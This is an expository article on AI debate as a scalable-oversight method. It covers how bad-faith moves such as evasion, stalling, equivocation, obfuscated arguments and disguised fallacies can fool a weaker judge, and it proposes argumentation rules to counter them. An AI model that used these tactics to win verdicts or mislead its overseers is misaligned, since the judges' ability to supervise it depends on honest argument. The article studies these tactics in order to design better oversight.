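# Detecting Bad-Faith Argument in AI Debate and Adversarial Oversight

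## What AI debate is and what counts as bad faith in it

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, decides between them. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check unaided, such as a proof thousands of pages long. Researchers hope that a judge who would never find the flaw in such a proof can still recognize it once an opponent as capable as the one defending the proof points it out.

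A debater can also win by avoiding the question, using up the time or presenting more material than the judge can review. Anyone who designs or assesses a debate protocol has to decide which of these moves to forbid, so they need to know what counts as bad faith.

### The game and its verdict

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge's instructions can be as simple as picking the debater who "said the most useful true thing". Rewards can also depend on the judge's confidence. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a version in which a judge who ends up 75 percent sure of answer A gives A's debater a small positive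 reward and the other debater a small negative one.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two uses of the verdict. It can serve as a training signal, where many verdicts shape the debaters until honesty is the best strategy. After that training, the system can give its answer without a debate. The verdict can also serve as a one-off check, when someone wants to catch a false answer before acting on it. A trick that fools the judge produces one wrong verdict in a one-off check, but in training it is rewarded, so the debater learns to use it again.

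Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed. They usually assign the consultant the right or wrong answer at random. This makes consultancy easy to beat, because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer, and a judge who hears both sides should do better. In a small experiment on school mathematics problems, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that truth had less of an advantage over falsehood under consultancy than when the judge heard no arguments.

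A fairer comparison lets the consultant choose its own answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one system solve a coding or logic problem and argue for its solution, then added a critic that was free to agree or disagree. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections, while other judges only summarized them. With only five pairings, these two conditions are a well-supported guess about when debate helps, and Elasky and colleagues present them that way.

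### Why lies should lose

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, without ever covering beaches, prices or Hawaii. If both debaters always pick their best reply, the line of argument they follow is evidence about the lines they left out, much as a novice can learn which of two Go masters is stronger by watching them play one game.

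Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, makes the claim precise. It replaces the human judge with a program H that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a single debater gives H a solution to check, H can handle NP, the questions whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify. If Bob can reply to Alice, she wins on question q when there is a statement x that H accepts whatever Bob's reply y may be, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further round adds another layer to this formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate with perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

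Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part. For a number with a hundred binary digits, about a hundred such steps reduce the dispute to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. The process is recursive because each round narrows the debate to one disputed part of the previous round.

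Irving and colleagues call all this an analogy, and it depends on strong assumptions. The debaters must be about equally strong, or one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Using the same model on both sides meets this requirement. The debaters must also play close to perfectly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should start from what the systems can learn, and cautions against concluding from the PSPACE result that people could supervise such powerful systems. Even strong play may fail on obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain an error neither debater can find in practice. Later protocols have made progress on these, though *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that the best-known one offers only average-case guarantees.

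The judge must get the last small step right, even when the right verdict goes against what they already believe. They must accept that refuting one point can be enough to win, which human debating contests do not teach. They must also be able to trust the evidence, because debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin. Judges differ in how well they meet these demands. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped people far more reliably than it helped weak models.

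Halving the range also depends on rules that oblige Alice to produce a number and Bob to pick a half. Ordinary language has no such rules, so Alice could reply that it depends what one means by "prime". The first experiment of Irving and colleagues suggests how much that freedom helps a liar. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit a picture showed, revealing six pixels between them to a judge who could not see the rest. Neither could lie about a pixel. The honest side won 88.9 percent of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but 74.4 percent when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, which let it change its story as it went.

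### Mistake, assignment, ambition, obstruction

Suppose the question is whether a new bus lane has shortened bus journeys to the hospital. Debaters A and B have read the city's survey, and the judge sees only what they quote from it. The correct answer is no, and the protocol has told A to argue for yes. An invented exchange might go like this:

1. A argues that the lane works and quotes the off-peak average, which fell from 19 minutes to 17.
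2. B replies that the all-day average rose from 21 minutes to 24. B has misread the table, which gives 23.
3. A pounces on the slip, supplies the right figure and tells the judge to be wary of B's other numbers.
4. B accepts the correction, points out that 23 is still more than 21, and asks whether A's yes covers the whole day or only off-peak hours.
5. A answers that "journey" has many senses, that B has ignored eleven other tables, and that someone who misreads tables is in no position to ask questions.
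6. B repeats the question, and the debate reaches its length limit.

B's figure of 24 is an honest mistake. It is false and favors B, but it is easy to see, and A corrected it in one line. In *Argumentative Bullshit*, Gascón (2021) observes that a counterargument is the fitting response to a sincere bad argument, because the arguer is at least trying to give a reason. He contrasts this with arguments made by people who don't care whether their reasons support the claim, which falls somewhere between error and deceit. A's eleven tables could well be arguments of this second kind.

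A's opening line defends a false answer that A was assigned. When a listener suggested letting models argue only for what they believe instead, Bowman replied that nobody can assume a model picks the side its evidence best supports, and compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. Having each debater argue one side also changes what a debater owes the judge. Jørgensen (2006) says in *The Relevance Of Intention In Argument Evaluation* that nobody can blame defense counsel for withholding the prosecution's arguments. A's quotation was accurate, and A labeled it as off-peak, so B knew exactly what to attack. A's conduct would be much harder to defend without that label.

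A's eagerness to correct the misread figure shows that A wants to win. Stevens and Cohen (2020), in *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality*, distinguish an adversarial attitude, which is arguing in order to win, from an adversarial stance, which is taking a role that sets one arguer against another. Someone can take the stance cooperatively, and someone with the attitude may treat an opponent's reasons with respect when that helps them win. A's correction was true and relevant whatever A's motive. In a zero-sum game, the honest debater also wants to win. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but saw that this would make things worse, since the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

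A's answer to B's question is the only obstruction in the exchange. The dispute had narrowed to what A's yes covers, and the answer keeps the judge from considering that. There may well be eleven other tables, but the answer obstructs even if every word of it is true.

### Intention or conduct

Ordinary usage ties bad faith to intention. The forum essay *"Bad faith" means intentionally misrepresenting your beliefs* gives the example of a prosecutor who argues a legal position he knows to be false. Kerbrat-Orecchioni (1981), in *Argumentation et mauvaise foi*, distinguishes arguing in bad faith from lying and holds that it often consists in using reasoning one knows to be faulty. *Sincere and Insincere Arguing* (Dalla Rosa and Mancini, 2024) gives the most exact account of this type. Someone who argues is committed to the conclusion being acceptable, the premises being acceptable, and the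 premises supporting the conclusion. They are insincere if they don't believe one or more of these. A speaker can therefore offer a good argument and believe every premise she states, yet be insincere because she is hiding a stronger argument that has convinced her of the opposite. It is also possible to offer a terrible argument sincerely.

By contrast, pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory of argument, treats fallacies as breaches of the rules for a critical discussion, an ideal exchange in which two parties test a standpoint on its merits. It holds speakers to what they have said, whatever they privately think. Douglas Walton likewise held that a fallacy needs no intent to deceive. Jørgensen reports both views but resists them. She gives the example of a Danish prime minister who promised before an election to preserve an early retirement program and cut it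 soon afterwards. A critic can fault him for breaking the promise without knowing what he was thinking. But the offense is more serious if the promise was a trick from the start, and a critic would have to know his intention to judge whether it was.

She is right about seriousness, but conduct is the better basis for defining bad faith in a debate protocol. On Dalla Rosa and Mancini's account, any debater who argues for an assigned answer it disbelieves is in bad faith, whatever it says. A's accurate, clearly labeled opening would count as bad faith, while its use of the eleven tables would not if A sincerely thought that they answered B. Nobody can tell from the transcript what A believes. Training does not depend on A's beliefs either, because a reward strengthens whatever behavior won, deliberate or not. Jørgensen also maintains that only humans can mislead, which would mean that AI debaters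 cannot act in bad faith.

Terzian and Corbalán (2024), in *Diabolical devil's advocates and the weaponization of illocutionary force*, reach a similar view from human cases. They argue that openly defending a position one doesn't hold is not wrong in itself, and that the main trouble with vicious devil's advocates is what they do. In one of their examples, the host of a radio program about street harassment invited tattooed women to call, and a man phoned and insisted on giving the other side. They argue that he would have disrupted the conversation just as much by singing "Bohemian Rhapsody".

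A bad-faith move is a contribution that helps its maker win by keeping the judge from seeing or settling the real disagreement. The ten rules of pragma-dialectics spell this out in more detail. An honest debater, one that defends the answer it believes correct and says nothing it believes false, can still make a bad-faith move, for instance by swamping the judge with true but irrelevant points. A plain lie, stated where the opponent can attack it, is not by itself a bad-faith move, because it leaves the opponent free to refute it, which is how debate is supposed to defeat lies.

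### A test for single moves

The test for bad faith is whether a move would still help the debater who made it if the judge fully understood it. Understanding a move here means knowing which point it answers and which it leaves open. It can't mean knowing the correct answer to the debate, because a judge who knew that would reject every argument for the other side, and B's honest misreading would fail the test along with A's evasion. A's correction of the misread figure passes because a judge who understands it perfectly still has some reason to check B's numbers. The eleven tables fail because they help A only while the judge mistakes them for an answer.

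The test gives the wrong result for delay. A judge may see that A is stalling and still have to rule when the debate reaches its limit, with the decisive question unanswered. If the rules then favor whoever has the fewest points against them, stalling works even though the judge recognized it. Prejudice causes a similar problem, because a judge can understand exactly how an argument appeals to their opinions and still be swayed. For obfuscated arguments the test gives no result, since neither debater can provide the understanding it requires.

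The judge is poorly placed to apply this test, because debate is designed for a judge who is weaker than the debaters. A designer can approximate the test on questions that experts have already settled by showing some judges only the transcript and others the same transcript with an expert's notes on what each move does. If a move's advantage disappears when judges have the notes, it depended on their confusion. Nobody can be relied on to write such notes for questions that are beyond every expert.

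## Choosing the standard: the rules of a critical discussion

When no expert can annotate a transcript, a designer can still write rules of fair argument, as long as someone can spot a breach without knowing the right answer. The most thoroughly developed set comes from pragma-dialectics, which van Eemeren and Grootendorst devised from the 1970s onwards for arguments between people who want to resolve a disagreement. A designer who borrows their rules has to find out which still work when the debaters only want to win and a judge decides the outcome.

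### Four stages and ten rules

The theory starts from the simplest kind of argument, in which one party, the protagonist, puts forward a standpoint and the other, the antagonist, doubts it. The protagonist gives reasons and the antagonist criticizes them until the protagonist withdraws the standpoint or the antagonist withdraws the doubt. If the antagonist also defends the opposite standpoint, the dispute is "mixed", and each party has one claim to defend and another to test. Two AI systems that argue for opposing answers are in a mixed dispute.

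A critical discussion has four stages. In the confrontation stage, the parties make clear what they disagree about. In the opening stage, they agree which facts to treat as undisputed, which rules to follow and who has to defend what. In the argumentation stage, they give and criticize reasons, and in the concluding stage they establish whether the standpoint has survived the criticism. People often pass through a stage without saying so, and an argument can go wrong because they never finished one. In the invented debate about whether a bus lane had shortened journeys to the hospital, A and B hadn't completed the confrontation stage when they began trading figures, because no one had established whether A's yes covered the whole day.

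Ten rules govern these stages. The list below simplifies the latest wording, from van Eemeren and Garssen (2023), *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, and gives an example of a fallacy that breaks each rule. Some older lists swap rules 7 and 8.

1. Freedom: neither party may keep the other from stating a standpoint or questioning one. Threats do this, and so do personal attacks that destroy the other party's credibility.
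2. Obligation to defend: whoever states a standpoint must defend it on request. Someone who says "You can take it from me that every war leads to another war" offers a personal guarantee where a reason is due.
3. Standpoint: an attack must address what the other party actually claimed. The straw man, an exaggerated or invented version of the claim, breaks this rule.
4. Relevance: only arguments that bear on a standpoint may defend it. Speakers who merely parade their own qualifications give no such argument.
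5. Unexpressed premise: a party may not invent assumptions for the other side or disown its own. An example is arguing that Paul must love cheese because he is Dutch, then denying any assumption about Dutch people.
6. Starting point: neither party may pretend that the two agree on something, or deny something they did agree on. The question "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" treats the cheating as common ground.
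7. Validity: reasoning that a party spells out in full must be logically valid. It is invalid to argue that journeys will be shorter if the bus lane works, that they are shorter, and that the lane therefore works.
8. Argument scheme: other reasoning must follow a suitable pattern, such as an analogy or an appeal to an expert, and follow it correctly. Citing an expert on a subject outside their field breaks this rule.
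9. Concluding: a party whose defense fails must give up the standpoint, and a party that has heard a conclusive defense must give up its doubts. The argument from ignorance, which takes a claim to be true because nobody has established the opposite, breaks this rule.
10. Language use: both parties must speak clearly and interpret each other accurately. Sliding between two meanings of a word is the usual breach.

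These rules make it easier to say what was wrong with A's last answer. A failed to defend its standpoint on request (rule 2), cited eleven other tables without showing that they mattered (rule 4), tried to disqualify B from asking questions (rule 1) and exploited the ambiguity of "journey" (rule 10). B could state any of these objections in a sentence, and the judge could check most of them against the transcript without reading the survey. Rule 2 also covers stalling, which the test for single moves missed, because refusing to defend a standpoint breaks the rule even if it doesn't mislead the judge.

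The latest version of rule 10 forbids parties to misinterpret each other *deliberately*, so a judge would have to know what a debater intended, which the judge cannot observe. An older version, in the appendix to van Eemeren's *Reasonableness in Situated Discourse*, requires each party to interpret the other as carefully and accurately as possible. The older version suits a debate protocol better because a judge can compare a paraphrase with the original.

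### Why these rules

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst require that their rules help to resolve disagreements and that arguers find them acceptable. As evidence that the rules meet the first requirement, they point out that the rules exclude the traditional fallacies. In *Brothers in arms*, Gascón follows the critic Popa in calling this circular, because the theory defines a fallacy as a breach of the rules. In *The Rabbit In The Hat*, Hansen (2002) describes the same circularity more favorably, as a process in which the idea of a critical discussion creates a need for rules and each new rule sharpens the idea. A debate designer can avoid this circularity by checking whether judges reach more correct verdicts with the rules than without them.

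The pragma-dialectical experiments addressed the second test. Between 1996 and 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and Bert Meuffels showed people short dialogues and asked them to rate one contribution from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). They tested 24 types of fallacy and compared each with a similar move that broke no rule. Direct threats scored 1.86 on average and abusive personal attacks 2.91, while the corresponding legitimate moves scored 5.41 and 5.29. Replications used participants from five countries, including Indonesia and Spain. The results are good evidence that people share the standards behind these rules, but the experiments covered only rules 1, 2, 8 and 9, and the researchers deliberately wrote clear-cut examples.

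One fallacy, *tu quoque*, scored above the neutral point of 4, with an average of 4.45. It is the charge that an opponent's words or deeds contradict its position. The readers' judgment was reasonable, since van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2006), in *Strategic Maneuvering*, accept that exposing an inconsistency can be a strong and legitimate move. Whether the move is legitimate depends partly on what counts as a statement made "on a different occasion". A debate protocol has to settle this, because cross-examination, in which a debater questions separate copies of its opponent, works by exposing inconsistent answers. The protocol should state that all copies speak for the same debater in the same discussion, so that a debater caught in a contradiction can't call the charge a fallacy.

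### Strategic maneuvering

People who argue usually want both to win and to be reasonable. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser call the attempt to do both strategic maneuvering. It involves choosing a topic, adapting to the audience and choosing a presentation, and a single move normally does all three. Maneuvering "derails" into fallacy when the wish to persuade overrides the commitment to a reasonable exchange and the arguer breaks one of the ten rules.

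Choosing a topic means picking the most favorable of the available points. A did this fairly when it opened with the off-peak average and labeled it as such. If A had presented that figure as an answer for the whole day, the topic would no longer have supported the standpoint, and the choice would have derailed. The choice also derails if a debater picks a comfortable topic instead of addressing a challenge it has to answer.

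Adapting to the audience means framing a point in terms the audience accepts. If the judge cares about patients, B might describe the delay by its effect on hospital appointments, which people would miss. This derails if sympathy for the patients replaces the evidence about journey times, or if B treats one of the judge's opinions as something A has agreed to. In an ordinary critical discussion, the audience is the opponent, who can reject a premise immediately. AI debaters address a judge, who may accept, without saying so, a premise the opponent would have rejected, so the opponent needs a chance to challenge it before the verdict.

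Presentation covers wording, order, repetition and humor. Van Eemeren's example comes from the Canadian House of Commons in 1970. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau opposed sending a government plane to Biafra because it would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. A member named Hees, who was known for his drinking, replied that he had bought the plane for the government and knew it could make the flight with the proper stops. Trudeau said the plane would not need to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. The joke made it practically impossible for Hees to keep up his objection and spared Trudeau from defending his own claim. Van Eemeren classes the joke as a breach of the freedom rule.

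The theory explains why fallacies go unnoticed, but a judge still needs the ten rules to decide when a maneuver has derailed. A fallacious appeal to authority and a sound one look alike, and listeners tend to presume that anyone who gives reasons is being reasonable. Van Eemeren and Garssen report experiments in which disguise made fallacies more acceptable. People found a threat less unreasonable when it could pass for advice, and an abusive attack less so when its target was posing as an authority. The low ratings for clear-cut fallacies are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will do against a debater that has learned to disguise fallacies.

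Whether a move is sound or fallacious also depends on the setting. A lawyer may appeal to precedent, but a scientist cannot show that a hypothesis is true that way. Questioning a witness's reliability is fair in a criminal trial, but questioning an opponent's would be out of place in an academic debate. A protocol therefore has to say what each rule means in its own setting. Van Eemeren does not consider an appeal to authority fallacious if the parties have agreed to allow such appeals and have agreed which authorities count. Without an agreement, the appeal may start a new dispute about whether it was legitimate. A debater could use that dispute to take up time, so it is wise to list the acceptable sources before the debate starts.

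Protocol designers need to make a similar decision about whether debaters may attack each other's reliability. When both debaters are copies of one model, an argument that the opponent's model makes mistakes with tables applies equally to the debater making it. A protocol could allow debater A to point out a particular figure that debater B misread, but forbid A to generalize about B's reliability.

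### Walton's alternative: unannounced shifts

Pragma-dialectics measures every argument against a single ideal. Douglas Walton instead distinguished several types of dialogue, each with its own goal. A persuasion dialogue aims to resolve a difference of opinion, an inquiry aims to increase knowledge and find proofs, and a deliberation aims at a decision about what to do. There are also negotiations and quarrels, and in a quarrel each side simply tries to defeat the other. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton, 1993) explains personal attacks, slippery slopes and loaded questions as shifts from one type of dialogue to another.

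Shifting from one kind of dialogue to another is not always wrong. Žagar (2018), in *Between Fallacies and More Fallacies?*, sets out Walton's test for an illicit shift. To apply it, we identify the kind of dialogue the parties began and the kind they have moved to, then check whether the new dialogue serves or blocks the goals of the old one and whether the parties agreed to the change. By this test, A's remark that B was in no position to ask questions was an illicit shift from persuasion to quarrel, because it blocked the question about the bus lane and B had not agreed to the shift.

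Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2007), in *The Contextuality of Fallacies*, object that Walton's "dialogue type" mixes a description of an actual practice, such as negotiation, with a norm for how people should argue in it. This makes the test hard to apply in everyday life, because two people may reasonably disagree about which type of dialogue they were having. A debate protocol avoids much of this difficulty, since its designer can state the dialogue's type and goal in advance.

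The types are less useful as a standard for the whole debate. In a zero-sum game each side tries to defeat the other, so if the debaters' goals determined the type, every AI debate would be a quarrel. The ten rules draw finer distinctions. Walton's test does help with a change of question, a kind of evasion that the rules describe less directly. Suppose A stops arguing that the lane has shortened journeys and starts arguing that the city should keep it. Its arguments may be excellent, but they belong to a deliberation that nobody proposed. The protocol can require a debater to announce such a shift and get the judge's permission first.

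### Which breaches a program could catch

A rule is more useful to a designer if software can enforce it, because the judge then has less to watch for. Pragma-dialectics began as a theory for human analysts. Visser (2016), in *A dialogue game for critical discussion*, found that nobody had yet built dedicated software for it, and recast the critical discussion as a game to prepare for such software. His rules specify how the game starts, which moves the players can make, which moves can follow which, how each move changes the players' commitments, and how the game ends. A commitment is a statement that a debater has made and must defend or withdraw.

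Such rules are easy to check when they refer only to the record. Lumer (2024), in *Rules for Epistemically Oriented Argumentative Dialogues*, quotes one from Walton and Erik Krabbe: after a challenge to a claim, the next speaker must either argue for the claim or retract it. A program can confirm that a reply is labeled as an argument or a retraction, but it is much harder to confirm that a reply labeled as an argument really is one. Lumer finds such rules too rigid, because a debater may be able to repair the claim instead. A protocol could therefore allow "amend" as a third label.

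The table applies the same distinction to all ten rules. "Partly" means a program could enforce the form of a move, but a person or an AI model would still have to judge its meaning.

| Rule | Matching breach in an AI debate | Could a program check it? | What the check would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Telling the judge to ignore whatever the opponent says | Partly | Guaranteed turns for both sides, and a judgment on whether a personal remark is relevant |
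| 2. Obligation to defend | Leaving a challenge unanswered | Yes for silence, partly for evasion | A list of open challenges, with a label on each reply: argue, amend or withdraw |
| 3. Standpoint | Refuting a stronger claim than the opponent made | Partly | An exact quotation of the claim under attack, and a judgment on whether the attack fits it |
| 4. Relevance | Citing tables that have no bearing on the question | Partly | A link from each argument to the claim it supports, and a judgment on whether it does support it |
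| 5. Unexpressed premise | Disowning an assumption that the argument needs | Partly | A written version of the missing premise for the debater to accept or reject |
| 6. Starting point | Saying that the opponent conceded something it never conceded | Yes, for explicit concessions | A record of commitments that each debater has confirmed |
| 7. Validity | Drawing a conclusion that does not follow | Yes, for formal arguments | A translation into logic, and a check that the translation keeps the meaning |
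| 8. Argument scheme | Citing an expert on a subject outside their field | Partly | A set of critical questions for each type of argument, and reliable facts about the source |
| 9. Concluding | Repeating a claim whose defense has failed | Only after a ruling | A definition of failure, or a judge who rules on each point |
| 10. Language use | Using "journey" in two senses | Partly | Definitions at the start, and a comparison of how each debater uses the terms later |

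A program can check rules 2 and 6 best, as long as the debaters put their challenges and concessions in a fixed form. Rule 7 applies only to reasoning that a debater has spelled out in full, so it suits a program less well than it seems to. Van Eemeren and Garssen note that people don't present most argumentative moves as logical derivations. Checking free text requires automatic fallacy detection, which has its own problems.

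Hansen's essay suggests a different way to enforce the rules, because it restates each one as a right of the other party. If A advances a standpoint, for instance, B has a right to have A defend it. A protocol could let debaters invoke these rights instead of having a program search for breaches. This would usually work in a zero-sum game, because a debater gains from exposing its opponent's breaches. But Hansen's list gives rights only to the two parties. If both debaters prefer to keep a term vague, neither will complain, even though the vagueness hinders the judge. A protocol should therefore also let the judge demand a definition or an answer.

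### Agreement and verdict

A critical discussion succeeds when the parties themselves reach a conclusion on the merits, but the debaters in an AI debate never need to agree. Gascón recalls van Eemeren and Grootendorst's distinction between resolving a dispute, which takes a joint conclusion, and settling it by other means, such as a vote. By that distinction, a judge's verdict settles the debate without resolving it.

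The rules are still useful. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser discuss adjudication, in which a third party ends the dispute and the two sides try to convince that person instead of each other. They regard most court rules as specific versions of the rules for critical discussion. Courts have rules about who bears the burden of proof, which facts count as common ground and what kinds of proof are acceptable. AI debate is also a form of adjudication, and its designer has to write equally specific rules.

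Rule 9 needs the most rewriting. A debater rewarded only for winning has no reason to give up its main answer, however badly the debate has gone. It can still concede smaller points if doing so barely hurts its chances of winning. B accepted the correction from 24 minutes to 23 because its case still held with the new figure. A protocol can encourage such concessions by instructing the judge not to count a prompt correction against a debater unless the verdict depends on the corrected point. The judge, rather than the debater, then decides whether the defense of the main answer has failed.

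The judge also has to draw an inference that counts as a fallacy under the theory. In his appendix, van Eemeren lists it as a breach of rule 9 to conclude that a standpoint is true because its defense succeeded, or because the defense of the opposite standpoint failed. A debate judge draws one of these conclusions in almost every verdict. The inference is reasonable only when the debaters are evenly matched and both argue well, because then a failed defense is evidence that no good defense exists. Otherwise, a failed defense may show only that one debater argued badly. In the experiments, readers gave the argument from ignorance a score of just 2.56, so human judges may resist this inference until someone explains why debate can justify it.

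A deeper objection is that pragma-dialectics does not aim at truth. Lumer argues that its goal is only a stated consensus under rules that the parties accept, and that it assumes truthfulness without demanding it. Gascón discusses an example from the critics Siegel and Biro, in which two racists follow the rules perfectly and agree not to vote for a Black candidate. Neither challenges the prejudice because they share it. Defenders reply that other disciplines should judge whether the premises are true. That may be acceptable for a theory of discussion, but the purpose of oversight is to get the right answer.

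Opposing rewards reduce this danger because each debater gains by attacking a false premise the other relies on. But some danger remains, because two copies of one model are likely to share many false beliefs, and a premise that both believe can enter the record as an agreed starting point. Rule 6 would then protect the error, since it forbids either side to deny an agreed starting point. A protocol should let the judge reopen a starting point or check it against a source that neither debater controls.

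The freedom rule has the opposite defect of permitting too much. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst grant an unconditional right to advance and question standpoints. They even accept that someone who has just lost a discussion may defend the same standpoint against the same opponent again. An honest debater in an AI debate can't walk away from such an opponent as people ordinarily can, so the rule needs limits on length and repetition before it can go into a protocol.

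### Attitudes, virtue and penalties

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst considered the rules only the first-order conditions for a critical discussion and added higher-order conditions. Second-order conditions concern the parties' state of mind, including their motivation to take part and their ability to reason validly and weigh competing arguments. Third-order conditions concern the social circumstances of the discussion. The designer of an AI debate controls many of these circumstances, such as access to evidence and the order of turns. The debaters' attitudes are harder to control, and training them to win works against their willingness to have their own answers tested.

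A debater that does not want the disagreement settled therefore fails a second-order condition even if it breaks no rule. It can look for obstructive moves that the rules permit. Lumer describes arguers who raise objections they know can be answered, simply to gain time and tire their opponent. These objections need not contain false statements, and each one looks like ordinary criticism on its own.

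Gascón concludes that rules need virtuous arguers, though his argument is mainly about people who mean well. Rules 7 and 8 require arguers to assess their own reasoning, and psychologists have found that people do this badly. In one experiment, participants accepted 71 percent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56 percent of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. People also tend to see bias in others and miss it in themselves, so they are tempted to dismiss an opponent as biased, which breaks rule 1. Since these biases are largely unconscious, knowing the rules and trying to follow them may not be enough. Gascón recommends cultivating traits such as intellectual humility and alertness to one's own errors.

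Institutions can work without every participant being humble. In court, for example, opposing counsel can object and the judge can impose penalties. Visser notes that pragma-dialecticians have always tried to improve argument both by teaching individuals and by redesigning the settings in which they argue. An audience can also enforce a minimum standard. Van Eemeren and Andone observe in *Argumentation and communicative practices* that rivals in an electoral debate may care mostly about making a good impression, but they must at least appear reasonable if they want others to take them seriously.

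This reply is stronger for AI debaters than for people, because training acts directly on a model's dispositions, while a fine may leave a lawyer's character unchanged. If a protocol consistently penalizes straw men, it can produce a debater that rarely uses them, whether the earlier ones were deliberate or came from an unconscious bias. The penalties would then serve the purpose that Gascón assigns to education.

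They can do so only for breaches that someone detects. A debater that loses points for obvious straw men may learn to represent its opponent fairly, or it may learn to build subtler ones. Appearing reasonable is enough to satisfy an audience that cannot tell the difference. The objection from virtue still applies here, because a debater that really wanted to settle the disagreement would not break the rules even when no one could detect it.

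The other limit concerns what a debater leaves out. Lumer argues that rules about behavior alone cannot oblige participants to share what they know. His alternative, a cooperative game called Disputation, requires players to say only what they believe and to admit weaknesses in their own position. Nobody can enforce those requirements without access to the players' beliefs. AI debate relies on the opponent to supply what a debater withholds, which works if the opponent knows the missing fact and has room to state it. Gascón normally wants arguments judged without regard to the arguer's character, but he makes an exception when the audience has to trust the arguer to provide all the relevant evidence. A judge who sees only what the debaters quote has to trust a debater in this way whenever the opponent cannot supply what is missing.

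### Holding language models to the rules

*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, including Visser, 2025) is the most direct proposal to apply these rules to language models. It proposes that models make the moves of a critical discussion, such as expressing doubt, rebutting arguments and offering alternatives. Its three principles correspond roughly to rules in the list above. A model should give relevant arguments (rule 4), take responsibility for its claims by providing evidence (rule 2), and leave the user free to continue the conversation (rule 1).

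Musi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a child who asks ChatGPT how to persuade their parents to buy a new smartphone. ChatGPT gives a list of tactics, and they fault it at every stage of a critical discussion. It does not question the child's position, ask about the reasons behind it or consider counterarguments, and it leaves the conclusion fixed from the start. The criticism is partly unfair, because the child asked for advice, not a critical discussion. Walton's account would treat these as different dialogues with different goals.

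As a remedy, Musi and colleagues wrote a prompt that makes one model play four parrots. The Socratic parrot challenges starting points, the Cynical parrot rebuts arguments, the Eclectic parrot offers other perspectives, and the Aristotelian parrot criticizes reasoning and points out fallacies. They tried the prompt with ChatGPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all much weaker than current models. Each model questioned the child's reasons, though Llama used only two parrots. The examples show that a short prompt can elicit the moves of a critical discussion, but Musi and colleagues did not measure whether users reasoned better afterwards.

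The parrots are meant to exercise the user's critical thinking, and none of them gains anything by winning. The examples therefore cannot show whether a model would keep to the rules when breaking them would help it win. In one exchange, the child said that all their friends had new smartphones and that their own was a bit old. Claude's Aristotelian parrot called this an appeal to popularity, although the phone's age is a separate and good reason. A debater with something to win could use the same label to get a sound argument thrown out along with a weak one.

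## Making debaters answer: evasion, shifting meanings and cross-examination

Rules that require debaters to defend their claims achieve little if the judge can't tell an answer from an evasion. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they tested debate with people in place of AI systems. They tackled evasion by making debaters commit to written claims and argue about one at a time. Dishonest debaters then relied on claims with two meanings. In response, the researchers added cross-examination, in which a debater questions copies of its opponent from earlier in the debate, which have no access to what was said later.

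### Physics problems and lay judges

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which two debaters understood a physics problem and the judge did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other tried to win with a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing.

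The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that the debaters could reliably answer, and that no single argument would settle. A question about slinkies, the toy springs, caused trouble because videos showed what a slinky does but the debaters couldn't explain why. They could offer only that observation, so there was no chain of reasoning for the debate to test.

At first, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. They dropped this plan, partly because judges recruited online rushed through the task. Even with clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour judging, debates didn't work reliably. The team then set a target of more than 90 percent correct verdicts, with at most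 ten minutes per judge. They wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, and a target this high was quicker to check than a small statistical difference.

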